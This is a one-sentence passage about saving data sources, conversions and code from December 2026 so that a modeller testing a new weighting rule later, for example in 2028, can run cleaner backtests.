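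The saved versions also make later backtests much cleaner, because a modeller testing a new weighting rule in 2028 could start from the sources, conversions and code saved in December 2026 instead of reconstructing from memory what people knew then.
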